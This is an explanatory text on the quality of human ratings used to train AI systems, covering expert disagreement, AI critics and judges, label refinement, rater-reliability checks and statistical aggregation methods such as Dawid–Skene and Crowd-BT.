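Experts can see more of the differences, but they don't always agree on how to judge them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each. The messages ranged from mild to severe and from veiled to explicit, and their subjects included suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating guide and discussing practice examples. Each then rated every reply alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

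Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 are poor under the guideline they followed.

| What the scale measured | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
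|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The scale with the lowest figure measured how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, called Expert C in the paper, gave a high mark only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A's average score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1.

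In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure if the user closed the chat and never tried again. Expert C worried about how little a chatbot knows of a user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect distinct, defensible professional frameworks, and that averaging the ratings produces a standard that none of the three holds.

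The interviews support this well on boundaries, where Expert C could state the rule. The case is less certain on the other scales because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing information. Expert B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and may imagine different people. A fuller description of the user might bring their ratings closer together without changing anyone's clinical philosophy.

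The figures also don't measure how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed about which of two replies was better. This form of the intraclass correlation counts one marker's consistent strictness as disagreement. If C marked every reply one point below A, the correlation would fall, even though they would always prefer the same reply. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so the disagreement could harm them less than one would expect from a correlation of 0.087. On boundaries, though, C's marks would have produced mostly ties.

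Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the subjects that divided the psychiatrists most. On a five-point scale, ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points for replies at risk of supporting suicidal thoughts, against 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the figure for replies at risk of reinforcing hallucinations was marginally higher, at 0.602. The researchers think that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how firmly an AI should direct someone in danger. One wants the chatbot to send the user to a crisis line at once, while another fears that doing so will end the only conversation the user was willing to have. Psychiatrists have no quick way to find out who is right, since the consequences may take months to appear.

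The researchers doubt that more discussion would settle such disputes, because someone would have to abandon a reasonable position. But a developer doesn't need the psychiatrists to share a philosophy. It could decide that every reply about self-harm must include a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and the three could probably apply that rule with few disagreements. Their ratings would then extend the developer's judgement, in Coyne's terms, and the developer would have to answer for the rule. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts should declare their framework before they start, and that developers should keep the ratings labelled by framework and send replies that divide the experts to a human for review.

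### What careful expert rating costs

Experts in another field, AI safety, agreed even less at first. To test how well AI models judge research ideas, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026, *TASTE*) paid ten AI safety researchers professional rates to score research proposals that a model had written. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of researchers in the other pair.

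| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the experts agreed about half the time, as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose, to 68%, only for the 65 of 353 preferences about which the researcher felt strongly confident afterwards. It reached 83% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, but fewer than 20 preferences met that condition. Jafari and colleagues had warned that long discussion can make experts conform to one another. Conformity can't explain the rise to 68%, because the comparison was with people who had not taken part in the same discussion.

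A developer who copied this method would pay for many expert judgements and discard most of them. The judgements kept would also be the easier ones. A reward model trained only on confident, clear-cut preferences has no training examples of the proposals that experts find hard, but a policy will still produce such answers and the reward model will still score them.

More time might help. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The schedule that Baig and colleagues describe matches that figure, with six minutes of solo reading and four of discussion. They used transcripts of the discussions to sort the causes of disagreement, and some of the disagreement seems to result from haste.

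| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

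### AI critics

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for about a third of these disagreements. An AI assistant could help with these problems by showing the rater a critique along with the answer. The rater would then only have to check whether the error described in the critique is real, rather than search for one.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with a model trained to criticise code. Ye and colleagues note that the model found flaws in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, so raters still have to know enough to reject a bad critique. Otherwise, a confident but wrong critique can mislead them just as a confident but wrong answer can.

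Critiques help less when the raters disagree about values. A critic could have pointed out to Expert A that a reply didn't remind the user that they were talking to an AI, but A had presumably noticed this and didn't think the reply needed a reminder.

### AI in place of the raters

AI raters are cheaper than human raters and give more uniform judgements, but those judgements can still be wrong. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) had several models judge whether a summary was supported by its source article, using the human raters' instructions. The models matched the human labels between 70% and 74% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters.

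Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, a developer who uses the second model to check the first learns little, because both will tend to make the same mistakes. A smaller model trained for this task correlated more closely with the human labels than any of the general models did, at 0.59 compared with 0.50 for the best of them. Part of its lead may come from learning the raters' habits as well as the task, and newer general models may have closed the gap.

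Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* to test whether models can stand in for experts when answers can't be checked automatically. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models of the time at general work.

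With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably, but it does show some of their weaknesses. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on the affected pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

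The 77% measures agreement among researchers on pairs picked for being clear-cut. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model could in principle score badly because it was right where the researchers were wrong.

### Correcting the examples instead

Ye and colleagues change what raters' comparisons are used for, without trying to make the raters more reliable. Before a chatbot learns from comparisons, it usually learns to imitate example answers written by people. On hard tasks, those examples contain mistakes too. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether comparisons from unreliable raters could correct what the chatbot had learned from those mistakes.

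They first tried direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. To simulate unreliable people, they used small models to write the examples and make the comparisons for training larger ones. The tasks were school mathematics, database code and safe replies to instructions. Training on these comparisons brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the larger models worse, although the method worked when the comparisons were perfect.

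The penalty τ for moving away from the starting policy was hard to set, because only a narrow range of values gave any improvement. When τ was small, the policy learned the raters' mistakes. A large τ prevented this, but it also kept the policy close to the starting policy, which had already learned the mistakes in the examples.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the examples:

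1. Split the examples into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen, since it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its own half.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the rater prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the examples in each round of the simulations.
5. Train a fresh model on the corrected examples, and repeat.

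Even mediocre raters can improve the examples. Suppose that 35 of 100 example answers are correct, and that the models' new answers are correct 40% of the time, independently of the old ones. Both answers will then be correct for about 14 questions, and exactly one for about 47. If the rater picks the correct one 60% of the time, the examples keep or gain a correct answer for about 28 of those 47 questions, which raises the total from 35 to about 42. This ignores the limit on replacements, which would spread the gain over several rounds. Because each round starts training afresh, the new model doesn't inherit the old model's errors directly, and no penalty is needed to keep it close to a flawed starting point.

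Label refinement beat direct preference optimisation in all four simulated settings. The raters were still necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples with the models' answers without asking anyone.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the online workers, who supplied 1,000 hurried example answers and 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds for each method. Label refinement again performed better. The workers compared everyday answers fairly reliably, so this mainly tested how well the methods correct poor examples when the raters are decent. It doesn't show what would happen if people compared answers they couldn't check. Ye and colleagues also didn't test the older procedure with a separate reward model, so the results may not apply to it.

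The method also depends on how often raters pick the correct answer. In the calculation above, the examples get worse if they do so less than about 45% of the time. Random guessing would stay above that threshold, but raters who can't check the facts and go by a confident tone could fall below it. Each round would then replace correct answers with more convincing wrong ones.

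## Measuring rater quality

Ratings can improve a model or make it worse, depending on how often raters pick the better answer. Developers can rarely observe this directly, because they mostly collect ratings for tasks where nobody has a list of correct answers. Instead they use test questions, attention checks, timing, agreement between raters, and repeated items, each of which catches only some bad ratings.

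### Test questions and attention checks

A test question, also called a golden question, is an item whose answer the developer knows, mixed in with the real work. It measures a rater's accuracy directly, but only on items clear enough to have a known answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that test questions for preference data need nearly certain answers and should look like ordinary items.

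Careless raters are easier to detect on questions where careful people nearly all agree. Suppose a rater flips a coin on 40% of items and judges the rest carefully. If 98% of careful people choose answer A, this rater chooses it 79% of the time, a difference of 19 points. If only 65% of careful people choose A, the difference is 6 points. For the difference to reach twice the sampling error, a developer needs about 18 questions with 98% agreement, or about 270 with 65% agreement.

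Raters who recognise a test can save their effort for it, so the test's format matters. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to help pick suitable test questions from existing preference data. In experiments on Prolific, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than attention checks that told people which answer to give.

Attention checks of that kind show only that someone read the instruction. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked people in the United States to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful AI answer would be. Three extra items told them to choose a score within a given range, such as 40 to 60. The researchers excluded 8 of 108 people for failing at least one. They also included six clear-cut prompts. The harmless ones, such as a request for help with a CV, averaged 7, and the plainly dangerous ones averaged 92.

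Such checks can remove a noticeable share of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But a few checks can't guarantee steady attention, since a rater who stops reading on one item in ten will still pass three checks about 73% of the time. Attention checks also don't show whether a rater who reads carefully knows the answer.

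Timing data takes even less effort to collect, because the software already records it. It can expose people who answer faster than anyone could read. Participants in *PluriHarms* took a median of 65 minutes, including a two-minute break and 60 survey questions, which leaves at most about 25 seconds for each prompt. That is enough to read a sentence or two, but it would be suspiciously quick for comparing two long answers. Once raters take long enough to read the material, time is a poor guide to quality, because an expert may spot an error at once and a slow rater may have left the room. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which tests a way of rating several translations together, counts less time per passage as an advantage.

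### Agreement between raters

When no item has a known answer, developers usually compare raters with each other. The raw percentage of matching answers can mislead, because two people who answer at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

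Suppose two raters sort 200 messages, and each calls 180 harmless and 20 harmful. They agree on 170, or 85%. By chance, they would both say "harmless" 81% of the time and both say "harmful" 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Each rater calls 20 messages harmful, but only 5 of these are the same, compared with 2 expected by chance. The 85% does not show how little the raters agree on harmful messages, which matter most to a safety team.

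Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger groups, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa when everyone rates every item and Krippendorff's alpha when different people rate different items. Large rating projects usually have different people rating different items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

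Agreement on chatbot answers is often modest. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students judging each pair. The students could choose either reply or neither, and the two made the same choice 59% of the time. A version of kappa that treats "neither" as halfway between the replies was 0.40. When the students scored each reply separately, the preferences implied by their scores matched 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38. Comparisons were barely more reliable than scores in this study, though they may be quicker to make.

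Dropping the pairs on which the students disagreed most raised the kappa for comparisons from 0.40 to 0.64. That doesn't show that the remaining labels were better, because removing disagreements would raise agreement even if everyone had answered at random. Pairs that divided the students in one format also seldom divided them in the other, so a developer who filters out "ambiguous" items may be removing pairs that raters disagreed on because of the question format.

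A low kappa may result from careless raters, hard items or differences in people's values, and kappa alone can't distinguish between these causes. Statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement, but they rely on assumptions about why people disagree.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Raters can agree often and still be inaccurate, because they can share a mistake. In the earlier example, careful raters choose the better answer 73% of the time, while raters who share a taste for confident language choose it 12% of the time. Two careful raters will agree on 61% of these pairs of answers and two biased raters on 79%, so a developer who hired on agreement would pick the biased raters. If the better answer appears equally often on the left and the right, kappa is 0.21 for the careful raters and 0.58 for the biased ones.

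Strict instructions can produce the same problem. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of researchers who worked hard to make their coders agree on how violent television programmes were. The coders did agree, but the researchers' rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home recordings, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

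Kraus and Kroll, like Coyne, treat disagreement as a mistake on plain matters of fact but as legitimate on questions such as whether a remark is sexist. A rulebook detailed enough to stop people disagreeing about what is sexist may no longer describe what they mean by the word. For such tasks, Kraus and Kroll prefer short practice sessions, simple instructions and a small pilot study in which researchers read the disagreements and work out which ones result from bad task design.

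Agreement among AI raters calls for the same caution. Dsouza and Kovatchev, like Gehrmann, found that language models agreed with each other more than people did. A company that replaced people with models would therefore see higher agreement even if its labels were no better.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating items avoids the problem of legitimate disagreement, because it compares each rater only with their own earlier answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this method with the usual industry practice of checking raters against an expert.

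Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, each with a settled view. A careful rater will agree with an equally careful expert only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so agreement with the expert barely distinguishes the two raters. If both see the item again a week later, the careful rater should repeat the earlier answer almost every time, and the coin-flipper half the time.

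How consistently raters repeat their own judgements depends on what they are judging, so an average over all criteria can hide an unreliable one. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) tested ratings of the narration that describes films for blind viewers. When raters repeated their overall quality scores, kappa was 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 for whether the text was ungrammatical or clumsy, but was 0.04, hardly better than chance, for whether a description had a "contextual gap".

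People also repeat strong preferences more consistently than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants compared the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better", which made the labels more reliable but the test easier.

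A rater's preferences can differ between two question formats about as much as two raters' preferences differ in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's direct choices with the preferences implied by that student's separate scores for the same replies. The two matched 60% of the time, while direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time. Kappa was somewhat higher for the same student, at 0.50. Some of the mismatch may arise because the formats lead students to focus on different qualities. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from each rater's own inconsistency.

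Scores on a long scale can't be expected to match exactly. *Contrastive ESA* compares the average gap between a person's two scores for the same translation with the average gap between two people's scores. If the gaps are similar, most of the disagreement between raters could come from each rater's own inconsistency.

Having raters judge some items twice is fairly cheap. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a position paper discussed earlier, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

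They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater's true consistency is 80%, the result from 20 repeats will often fall anywhere between about 62% and 98%. That is usually precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank two decent raters.

Showing a rater the same comparison twice also doesn't reveal errors they make every time. A rater who always prefers the longer answer gets a perfect score for consistency, as does one who remembers their first choice and repeats it.

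### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Most of these measures assume that a rater has an opinion and may report it badly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether the rater has an opinion. They draw on six decades of research into surveys and decisions to distinguish several things that can produce a rating.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. People answered to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant. A rater paid to score a chatbot's "hello" is in a similar position, because the form requires a number whether or not they have an opinion.

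A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In a well-known experiment, people's choices depended on whether researchers described a treatment as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. A rater asked about a cautious answer on a political topic might think first of its balance and score it highly, or think first of its evasiveness and mark it down.

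Other raters have firm opinions but interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical, so they could agree completely about the merits of an answer and still give it different scores. Showing each rater the same item more than once can't reveal this, because each applies their own definition consistently.

| What lies behind the rating | How to test for it | What to do |
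|---|---|---|
| No opinion (non-attitude) | Show the same item again later | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| A preference constructed on the spot | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Ask more specific questions, and treat the rating with caution |
| A different reading of the criterion | Check whether particular items divide groups who otherwise judge alike, or interview raters | Define the criterion with concrete examples |
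| Confusion or inattention | Look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| A genuine preference | Check that the rating survives both repetition and rewording | Use it for training |

The categories suggest different fixes, but a test result doesn't always show which category applies. A person with no opinion and a person torn between two good arguments can both change their answers from one day to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their classifications depend on interpreting the content.

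### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM and *PluriHarms*, both of which record scores on roughly a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (36%) were inconsistent. The average gap in the inconsistent pairs was 34 points in PRISM and 42 in *PluriHarms*.

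Both counts include people who were rating properly. The 673 *PluriHarms* observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from raters who scored that prompt clearly higher, as they should have. If we count only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and cases where raters scored the less harmful prompt clearly higher, 78 of the 673 observations (12%) are inconsistent.

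The PRISM count has a similar weakness. The prompts were identical in 135 of its 136 pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. In the rest, a person had given different scores to different answers, as the scoring is meant to allow. In a further check in the same paper, the rate was 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs. This larger group may consist mostly of different models' answers to the same prompt, since PRISM has about 8,000 opening prompts with up to four answers each, which would give up to 48,000 such pairs.

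The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
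| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. They also report that every inconsistency on greetings and other generic exchanges was a non-attitude, while none on subjective or value-laden topics was. They take this as support for their categories, but they classified each case partly by its type of content, so their method partly produces the pattern.

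Some of the swings may also have ordinary explanations. Kirk and colleagues showed participants up to four answers at once, so the same greeting could have appeared beside a better reply on one occasion and a worse one on another. A participant who used the slider to rank the answers against each other could reasonably have scored the greeting differently each time. Several of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which might only mean that the participant left the slider in the middle.

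Three of the seven prompt pairs in the *PluriHarms* data asked for essentially the same thing in different words. Raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about finding flaws in software, and 24% for two requests to run a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, which one person scored 100 and 0.

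Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that raters construct their preferences from surface wording, but ignorance could produce the same result. People who don't know how reactors work may not realise that the two requests are equivalent, and may go by whichever phrase sounds more alarming. One version scored 15 points higher on average across all raters, so the wording affected the group as a whole, not only a few erratic individuals.

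On the four pairs that differed in substance, 8% of ratings went clearly the wrong way. One person scored a description of children tormenting a stray cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. The researchers also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) shifted by at least 15 points on reworded prompts.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each *PluriHarms* rater an inconsistency ratio to find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, measured how widely a rater's scores varied within each theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the rater has a settled view of the theme, and a ratio near 1 that they don't. Most raters averaged below 1, and there was no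 separate cluster of bad raters.

The half of raters with the higher ratios scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If this finding holds up, it matters more than the strange individual scores, because inconsistent raters would bias the labels towards lower harm.

But people may get a high ratio, and so look inconsistent, because they noticed real differences between prompts. Li and colleagues used prompts ranging from benign to plainly harmful. Suppose one person scores five prompts about animal cruelty between 90 and 95, and another scores them 30, 50, 70, 85 and 95. The second person will tend to have the higher ratio and the lower average, yet may have read the prompts more carefully. People who score nearly every prompt on a theme close to the top of the scale look both strict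 and consistent, so some of the correlation between strictness and consistency could come from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

The paper's appendix also casts doubt on the claim that 18.6% of verdicts flip when developers remove inconsistent raters. The researchers simulated panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11 (7%). The 18.6% matches the two added together, so keeping only consistent raters appears to flip closer to 11% of verdicts.

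Verdicts also flipped unusually easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Removing the inconsistent half of the raters would raise the average score by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups. That could move a prompt from 47 to 53, but it would not change the verdict on one that nearly everybody scores at 10 or 90. Far fewer verdicts might change on ordinary chatbot traffic, most of which is probably not borderline.

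A flipped verdict also doesn't show which label was right, because there is no outside standard for how harmful the 150 prompts are. Removing permissive raters improves the data if they are inconsistent because they are guessing, but if they are making finer distinctions than others, it makes the reward stricter while looking like routine quality control. A developer who removes inconsistent raters should at least check whether they tend to be more permissive or stricter than the rest.

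Developers can't avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring a particular kind of person. Age, education, income, politics, psychological measures and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined barely predicted who would be inconsistent. The ratio varied more between themes than between people. This suggests spending less effort finding bad raters and more finding questions that people can't answer consistently.

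### Objections

Inattention probably explains a small part of the strange scores, and the difficulty of the subject much more. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that everyone in the *PluriHarms* data had passed the attention checks, and that the same people separated clearly harmful prompts from clearly harmless ones. Three checks in an hour prove little, but the Goldman Sachs questions also suggest that inattention was not the main cause. Random lapses should have produced large gaps on those questions too, but only 5% of raters had one, compared with 24% for the reactor requests.

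Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise, and that developers could extend the noise model. The researchers are sympathetic, but point out that the usual models assume random errors that average out, while these errors vary systematically with wording and task design. A developer would have to find those patterns with tests like these before building a model that represents them.

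This objection is strongest for non-attitudes, because random scores for greetings do little harm when nobody cares which greeting they get. Constructed preferences are more dangerous, since a phrase that alarms most raters leads them to make the same error.

RLHF works well in practice, which may suggest that the data is good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues offer several possible explanations for this, but don't claim to know which is correct. The faulty ratings may not matter for everyday requests, models may learn the stable patterns despite them, or the human evaluations that show success may contain the same faults as the training data.

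A developer could test how filtering ratings affects a reward model by training one model on all the ratings and another on only those that stay the same under repetition and rewording, then comparing the two on questions with known answers. Ghafouri and colleagues did not run this test, and they describe the effect of filtering on reward models as an open question. They suggest easier changes that don't depend on the result, such as leaving greetings out of preference data, asking about accuracy and clarity separately instead of overall quality, and letting raters answer "unsure" without losing pay.

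## Estimating each rater's reliability and weighting the ratings

A developer can estimate how reliable each rater is and give the more reliable ones more weight, instead of filtering raters, which means keeping or discarding all of a person's ratings. Test questions make reliability easy to estimate, but statistical methods can also estimate it without known answers, from which raters agree with each other.

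### Reliability without an answer key

Suppose three raters choose between two answers on many items and make their mistakes independently. The first rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of the items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

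The left side is 0.16 for the pairs that include the first rater and 0.04 for the remaining pair. If all three raters do better than chance, the only solution is that the first is right 90% of the time and the others 60% each.

A mirror-image solution, in which the raters are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, produces the same agreement figures, so a developer has to assume that raters mostly do better than chance. The method also needs raters to judge many of the same items. Distinguishing 52% agreement from the 50% expected from random guessing takes about 2,500 shared items.

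### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general method for medical records, where observers make errors and the true answer may not be available. The documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version of the algorithm, describes two alternating steps, one for the labels and one for the raters' error rates. In practice the procedure runs as follows:

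1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time labels an item A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time label it B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is right. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds favour A by 4 to 1, even though the majority chose B. Each vote has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's reliability. The weight is 2.20 for the 90% rater and 0.41 for a 60% rater, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one.

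The algorithm has to estimate these reliabilities. The table shows a simplified version that starts from the majority vote, with one reliability figure per rater and unlimited data.

| Round | First rater's estimated reliability | Each other rater's | Probability of A on the disputed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 4 | 77% | 66% | 48% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
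| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The weaker raters look reliable at first because their own votes helped decide the majority. Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure", and here the disputed item takes six rounds to tip towards A, while the estimates take many more to settle.

The full algorithm estimates how often each rater gives each response to each true label, so it can represent raters who make one kind of error more often than another. For example, a rater might recognise 60% of harmful messages and call only 2% of harmless ones harmful. A "harmful" rating from this person multiplies the odds that the message is harmful by 30, while a "harmless" rating divides them by only about 2.5.

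### Crowd-BT and reversed raters

For comparisons, a developer wants a score for each answer rather than a category. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, therefore combined the idea with the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater k a parameter ηk, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = ηk × P(A beats B) + (1 − ηk) × P(B beats A).

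Crowd-BT gives each rater a reliability, η, and takes P(A beats B) from the Bradley–Terry formula. At η = 1 the rater's choices follow that formula. At η = 0.5 the rater chooses at random, so their choices have no effect on the scores. At η = 0 the rater's choices are reversed, perhaps out of malice or because they misread the question and picked the worse answer each time. Crowd-BT can learn as much from a fully reversed rater as from a perfect one by reversing their votes.

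Raters with a positive rationality parameter β make fewer mistakes as the gap between answers grows, whereas in Crowd-BT a rater with η = 0.9 gets one in ten comparisons backwards however obvious the choice is. η therefore describes misclicks better than it describes hard judgements.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters making 4,000 comparisons among 100 objects and measured how many pairs of objects each method ordered correctly. One version of Crowd-BT initially assumed that every rater was perfect, and another started from each rater's results on five test pairs.

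| Raters' average reliability | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming perfect raters | Crowd-BT, with five test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

Crowd-BT did well even when the raters' average accuracy was 50%, because the raters varied widely and it could learn both from the good ones and from those who usually reversed the correct order. When most raters were worse than chance, it found the mirror-image solution and ranked the objects in nearly reverse order. Five test pairs per rater were enough to prevent this.

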